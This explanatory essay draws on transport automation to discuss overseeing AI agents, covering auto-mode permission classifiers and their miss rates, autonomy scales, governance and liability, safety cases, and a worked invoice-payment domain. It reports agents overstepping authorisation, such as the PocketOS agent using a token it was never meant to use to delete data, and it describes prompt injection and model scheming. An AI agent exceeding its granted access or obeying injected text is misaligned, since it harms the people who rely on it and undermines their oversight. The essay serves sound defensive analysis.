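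The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose data was at risk, but they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the study. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

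### How an automated check replaces the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which of the agent's actions a second model checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them. The second model examines almost everything else, including commands and connections to other services.

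This model sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's reasons, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then checks flagged actions more carefully. If it still blocks the action, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user has to step in.

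In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a significantly higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because the check doesn't cover some file edits.

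Auto mode runs outside the agent but still relies on a model's judgement, so it is less dependable than a credential that lacks permission to delete anything. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission decisions a user has to make, but the user still makes the remaining ones. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 percent. At that rate, a developer who used to see 100 requests a day would see 16, and might be more likely to read them.

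### How much freedom agents get in practice

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with its models. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval about twice as often as new users did. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

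In agents that developers had built themselves using Anthropic's models, people had some oversight of 87 percent of actions in simple tasks but only 67 percent in complex ones. The lower figure is worrying if complex tasks are also riskier, though these tasks often have too many steps for anyone to sensibly approve each one.

Anthropic concluded that users gave agents less freedom than the models could handle. That may be changing. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely. In October, Anthropic announced it would make auto mode the default in most of its apps for individuals and small teams. Checking every action by hand would be a lot of work, since Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week on it, according to Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions.

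All these figures describe one company's models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 widely used agents from many developers. It records 45 facts about each from public documents and correspondence, but includes no tests of the agents.

Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they could run without supervision. Only nine had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, and nine had no documented safeguards against harmful actions. Some agents may have protections that their developers haven't described, but a customer choosing between them can't know that.

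Approval rules also varied. Some coding agents asked before every file edit or command, while some browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, worked on its own once the user gave it a task. Business agents often started automatically when an email arrived or a database changed, and ran without human involvement.

### Scales of autonomy

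Staufer and colleagues rated the agents on a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Like the railway scale, it grades automation by what people still have to do.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and decides |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over |
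| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or needs approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone while the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still ask before every step, and a simple one can run unattended. They warn that Level 4 users may approve requests without thinking, as Anthropic's testers did.

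One proposal is for an independent body to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer that added a tool would have to renew it. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then give it more help until it succeeded. This test would measure how much help an agent needs, but not whether it will ask before doing something dangerous.

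Other scales use different levels, and some use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. In one of them, the AI is the "consultant" at Level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues give the user that role at Level 3. A company that describes its agent as "Level 3" has to specify which scale it means. The business framework *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted Feng and colleagues' scale.

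A level of autonomy also doesn't show what an agent can access. A Level 5 agent that summarises public web pages can do much less harm than a Level 4 agent with access to a bank account. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) handles this by setting permitted actions separately from autonomy. It grades autonomy from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it can also delegate to other agents.

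The operational design domain (ODD) does more to fill that gap. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes using it for AI systems in general, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies it to agents in finance, where the domain covers the task, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The latter paper lists 52 possible uses in nine lines of business and proposes assessing an agent separately for each use.

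An agent should stop, refuse or ask a person when a task falls outside its domain. For example, a market research agent should refuse to help with margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money to cover losses. This works only if the agent recognises that the task is outside its domain, so a bank would be safer if it also denied the agent access to the margin-call system.

### What governments recommend

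Singapore launched a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide for companies using agents. IMDA recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, then checking whether the approval still works. It suggests, for example, monitoring how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves a complicated request within a second probably hasn't read it.

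In one of IMDA's case studies, the business software company Dayos divided up its internal IT work by scoring each kind of request on how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Resetting a password | Acts without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
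| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changing security settings | None |

This seems a sensible use of people's attention, because engineers review fewer than a third of the requests. The weak point is the sorting, since a password reset may be easy to reverse for most employees but dangerous for an administrator who controls the whole network.

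In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has a project on how companies could identify agents and control their permissions with existing security standards. Its work isn't binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that it often influences regulators and corporate buyers.

### Who is legally responsible for an agent?

The company that uses an agent generally can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Singapore's voluntary framework does not change organisations' legal accountability for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

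A Canadian tribunal applied the same principle in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But a company would find it even harder to deny responsibility for an agent it had given a password and a budget.

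California put part of this principle into law with AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, or that someone else shares the blame.

Agents can commit their users to contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because software formed it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A company whose agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100 may have to pay for them, so a spending cap protects the company better than arguing later that it meant to order 100.

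In a case like PocketOS, several companies could share the blame. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, so they would probably claim against it first. PocketOS could then claim against Railway over the token and the immediate deletion, or against Cursor's developer over the agent's behaviour. How much it recovered would depend largely on its contracts with them, and software suppliers usually limit their liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive wouldn't help a European company in the same position, because it doesn't cover a business's losses.

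## Which transport lessons carry over to AI agents, and where does the comparison fail?

The transport lessons that carry over best to AI agents are about limits that hold whatever the agent does, such as a cap on payments. Lessons that rely on a good track record carry over less well, because past performance is a poorer guide for an agent than for a truck. Outsiders can trick an agent with text, and its developer may replace the underlying model every few months.

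### Change the environment before trusting the operator

Metros install platform doors and mines control who enters, so the automated driver encounters fewer unexpected situations. A company can simplify an agent's surroundings too, for example by having suppliers enter the amount and order number in a web form instead of emailing invoices in any layout. The agent then has less to interpret, and ordinary software can reject an order number that doesn't exist.

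But software has no natural boundary like that of a haul road, which leads to only a few places. An agent with a network connection and a password can reach anything that accepts the password, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* acknowledges that firms with many old systems may struggle even to list every tool an agent can use, and recommends close scrutiny of any agent whose owner can't produce that list.

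Simplifying the environment can also remove the reason for using an agent, since much of its appeal is that it can handle messy emails and unfamiliar websites. If every invoice arrives in a standard form, ordinary software may be able to pay it, in which case the company should use that instead.

### Enforce limits in a separate layer

The closest equivalent to automatic train protection (ATP) for an agent is a limit built into the system it acts on, such as a cap on payments. Written instructions don't qualify because, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out, only the model enforces them.

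Automatic train protection (ATP) works because equipment can measure speed and distance. Much of the harm an AI agent can do depends on what its actions mean, which is harder to check. A payment system can confirm that a payment is below £2,000, but not that the supplier did the work well. A separate safety layer therefore limits the damage from an agent's mistake but doesn't prevent it.

A company can add a second AI model to judge meaning, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment with 224 programming problems, in which researchers combined programs from five models by majority vote. Reliability improved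 less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

Suppose an agent proposes one bad payment in every 100, and a second model that checks its payments misses one bad payment in 10. If their errors are independent, one payment in 1,000 is bad and gets through. If their errors are correlated and the checker misses half of the agent's bad payments, one in 200 is bad and gets through. The checker still halves the number of bad payments, but five times as many get through as when the errors are independent.

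### Name one accountable party

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes one company answerable for how a vehicle drives. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, similarly requires someone to be accountable for the decision to accept the remaining risk. It treats this decision as separate from technical evidence and legal permission, so a successful demonstration doesn't by itself authorise anyone to deploy the agent.

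But the accountable party may not be able to fix the fault. Aurora can correct its own driving software, but a company that uses an agent usually rents the model and can't retrain it. Making the user bear all the liability gives the developer less reason to fix the model, while making the developer bear it all means it pays for harm caused by customers who give their agents far too much access. The British rule for vehicle insurance is a reasonable compromise, in which one party compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

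The agent's owner inside the company needs the authority to restrict what it can do or switch it off. Without that authority, the owner could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system that someone else controls.

### Define a fallback

A driverless haul truck can usually stop and wait for help. *Agent Reliability Profiles* defines its levels of autonomy partly by what happens when the agent can't continue. At its second-highest level, a person takes over when the agent requests it. At the highest, the system has to reach a tested safe state by itself and notify somebody afterwards.

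Stopping isn't always safe for an agent. If it is moving customer records between two systems and stops after deleting the old copies but before saving the new ones, the records are gone. Within a single database, engineers can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but they can't take back an email that has already gone out. The company therefore has to decide in advance where the agent can safely stop, as a metro operator does when it has trains continue to the next station after an alarm.

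A fallback that works for one vehicle can fail when many use it at once. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries, and said police suspected a system failure.

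A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 overloaded a different fallback, in which Waymo's taxis ask people for confirmation. The taxis treat traffic lights that are out as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them in one day. But they sometimes requested confirmation first, and so many requests arrived together that slow responses added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). AI agents that refer difficult cases to people could overwhelm them in the same way, so a company should test its fallback with many agents asking for help at once.

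### Widen the domain in stages

Aurora launched its driverless trucks on one route, then added night driving and later driving in rain. A company can similarly start an agent on actions that are easy to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles* ranks 12 kinds of action, with reading and analysing data at the bottom, followed by drafting documents. Moving money, changing access permissions and creating other agents are near the top. The company should also be able to narrow what the agent is allowed to do after a problem, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

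The evidence for each stage may stop applying when the AI system changes. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies established methods for measuring software reliability to AI. A measured failure rate covers one configuration of the model, its instructions, its filters and the documents it can look up, and changing any of these can invalidate the result. Zhao cites research that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT released only months apart.

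Aurora has also changed its software and its trucks, but it decides when to release a new version. A company that rents a model may be able to postpone an update, but probably not forever. The sample profiles in *Agent Reliability Profiles* expire after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change significantly. Expiry is a sensible precaution, but a company that handles few cases may never collect enough evidence before its profile expires.

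### Do not count a passive monitor as a safeguard

The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was looking at her phone, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. *Agent Reliability Profiles* accounts for such failures of oversight by placing an agent in a more autonomous category if a company says that a person approves every important action but the logs show almost automatic approval.

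IMDA suggests monitoring reviewers' response times and rejections. The company can also insert incorrect proposals, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles* acknowledges that these tests need calibration and safeguards against using the results to punish staff.

A human monitor is still useful, because a person may notice a problem that nobody anticipated, such as the Yokohama train moving backwards. But a company shouldn't loosen the agent's other limits just because somebody is watching.

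### Where vehicles are a poor guide

A road sign can't change which customer an autonomous truck delivers to, but a sentence hidden in a web page or an invoice may act as a new instruction to an AI agent. This attack, known as prompt injection, is possible because the agent receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text.

Attackers make failure rates a poor guide to risk. Crash statistics describe traffic in which hardly anyone is trying to cause a crash, but an attacker looks for the rare input that works and then reuses it. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a

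1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of succeeding at least once. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate question from reliability, which requires its own analysis of possible threats.

One model also runs in many copies. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested whether ten agents using the same model could forecast better together than one alone. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. The number of independent forecasters they were worth is

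10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

The group of ten agents answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, so adding nine agents had no measurable effect on accuracy. The experiment used 50 questions and a few families of models, and other models may be less similar to one another.

Driverless vehicles share software too, as Wuhan showed, but each can only hit something nearby. Thousands of companies may use the same model for different purposes, and a new way to trick it could work at many of them within hours. Agents built on a shared platform can also inherit its faults. *Agent Reliability Profiles* warns that such a fault could affect every agent without appearing in any individual profile. It proposes a separate profile for the platform, and a breach of that profile would invalidate all the agents'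 profiles.

### Can a general-purpose model have an operational design domain?

A truck has one kind of task, while the same AI model might pay invoices, write software and answer medical questions. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf argues that the number of possible uses makes assessing a general model's risks "intractable" without a defined operational design domain (ODD). She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not a generic vehicle for every purpose. *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) also proposes extending the ODD concept from vehicles to AI law.

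McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home, the robot has to limit its force when it touches frail people. In a factory, its most important protection may be a way to disable it before maintenance. Even an electric car motor was difficult to assess without knowing the car, because engineers had to consider every possible arrangement of motors and wheels.

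The main objection is that nobody can describe an agent's domain completely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that general-purpose abilities set these agents apart from self-driving cars and chess engines. Even for driving, listing every situation within a domain is impossible, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) notes that domain descriptions are based on people's understanding of how conditions vary, so they can omit differences that nobody expected to matter.

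With language models, such differences can be tiny. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt format altered an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive, but "invoices in English" would still be a much vaguer domain than "this interstate in daylight". *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) supports using domains for agents, but says that guaranteeing safety when real conditions drift from those tested is still an open problem.

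A truck that leaves its domain may drive badly, whereas an agent may work very competently at something nobody approved. The PocketOS agent was good enough at solving problems to find a token it was never meant to use. A truck's domain mainly describes where it can drive safely, but an agent's domain also has to restrict what the agent can reach, so a description without enforcement is much less useful for an agent.

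Restricting what an AI system can affect is more promising when the restriction is enforced. *Bounded AI might be viable* argues that people can interrupt an accident before it becomes a disaster if the system's effects stay within a limited region. This is plausible for an agent that can only pay invoices, but less so for one that can run any program on the internet.

Some dangers don't depend on a model's intended use. McDermid and colleagues describe how AI developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human control. Restricting a model's operating domain to paying invoices offers no protection if somebody steals the model and uses it for something else, so developers still need to assess the model itself.

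Safety cases are also disputed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them for the most advanced models because safety cases can adapt as the technology changes, but concedes that harm is hard to predict when a model's workings are opaque and its uses open-ended. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Paterson, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single approach for both narrow and general-purpose AI that examines the whole system around the model.

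The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more sceptical. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he argues that companies probably couldn't protect very powerful models from the most capable states if they had to do so within four years, and that they would struggle to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* quotes his concern that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence about its risks.

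In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method. Developers tend to write a safety case when the model is nearly ready, and to base it on tests that found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers begin the safety case during design and keep updating it until the aircraft is retired. Tests without a crash are not enough to show that an aircraft is safe, because its safety depends on decisions made throughout its development.

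That answers part of Greenblatt's criticism, since anyone making a good safety case should collect evidence of risk from the start. It doesn't solve the technical problems of theft and scheming. The sceptics are probably right that no one can yet make a convincing safety case for a general model. Making one is much easier for a company deploying an agent for one narrow task, because it can base its case on limits that outsiders can test by trying to break them.

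### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay routine invoices. *Agent Reliability Profiles* describes a similar bank agent that investigates problem payments but may not move money. Paying invoices is riskier, so the company sets the following domain.

| Limit on | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Payees | Approved suppliers, using bank details already on file | The payment system, whose list of payees the agent can't edit |
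| Amount | £2,000 per payment | The payment system |
| Number | 40 payments between reconciliations | The payment system, which releases no more until a clerk finishes the check |
| Documents | Invoices that match an order and a delivery record | Ordinary software that compares the numbers |

In a reconciliation, the clerk compares the payments with the company's orders, deliveries and bank statement. The most the agent can pay out between two reconciliations is

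40 × £2,000 = £80,000.

This holds however badly the model behaves, provided the limits work. If the agent splits a £6,000 invoice into three payments, it gets around the limit on each payment but not the limit on the total. However, five copies of the agent with separate counters could pay out £400,000. *AI-GRACE* therefore recommends that a company's limits cover simultaneous actions and total exposure. The clerk also has to catch the bad payments, because the loss could reach £800,000 if false invoices went unnoticed for ten reconciliations.

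The fallback is to leave an invoice unpaid and queue it for the clerk. This is usually safe because most invoices allow days or weeks for payment. If the agent failed completely, the clerk would need 200 minutes to pay 40 invoices by hand, at five minutes each.

If an agent crashes after sending a payment but before recording it, it could pay twice when it restarts. Each invoice therefore needs a unique reference so that the payment system can reject duplicates, and the agent should check which payments have already gone out before it resumes. Restarting needs as much care as stopping because a machine may act on its last command, as the haul trucks did when they moved off in 2019.

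The company decides to consider widening the domain after 1,500 payments without an error. By the same calculation as for Aurora's collisions, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is

3 / 1,500 = 0.2%.

At that rate, a batch of 40 payments would contain 0.08 errors on average, with an average loss of at most £160. The £80,000 limit protects the company from a disastrous loss, and the company can use the error rate to decide whether the agent is worth using.

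If the clerk reconciles daily, the agent takes at least 38 working days to make 1,500 payments. With weekly reconciliation it takes almost nine months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

The 0.2 percent figure also depends on several assumptions. One is that the clerk finds every error. If the clerk finds only half of them, the upper bound doubles. Another is that errors are independent, but an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice may misread all of that supplier's invoices. Suppose the 1,500 invoices come from 30 suppliers, with 50 from each, and errors on the same supplier's invoices have a correlation of 0.1. They then provide as much evidence as

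1,500 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 254

independent invoices.

| What is true of the 1,500 payments | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and the clerk finds them all | 0.2% |
| Errors are independent but the clerk finds only half | 0.4% |
| The clerk finds all errors, but they cluster by supplier | 1.2% |
| An attacker chooses future invoices | None |
| A new model version behaves differently | None |

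If the record is good enough, the company could raise the maximum payout to £120,000 by allowing either 60 payments of £2,000 or 40 payments of £3,000. More payments of the same kind would be safer, because larger invoices may involve partial deliveries or complicated contracts that the agent hasn't handled. The agent could prepare those invoices for a clerk to pay until it has a record with them too.

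If someone attacks the system, future invoices may not resemble past ones. Text hidden in an invoice might lead the agent to conclude that a supplier has changed its bank account, but the payment system would still use the details on file. A dishonest supplier is harder to stop, because it can overcharge for real deliveries and stay within every limit. The clerk has to catch this, and shouldn't hand the job to another copy of the same model, which might accept the same false explanation. The £80,000 limit would still hold unless the attacker could change it or make payments outside the payment system.

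A new model version breaks the assumption that the agent stays the same. Before switching, the company can run the new version on the 1,500 old invoices without sending any money, which might take only a few hours. This test would reveal mistakes the old version didn't make, but not how the new one would handle unfamiliar invoices or new attacks. The company could therefore start the new version with 10 payments between reconciliations, which limits the payout to £20,000 while the new version builds its own record.
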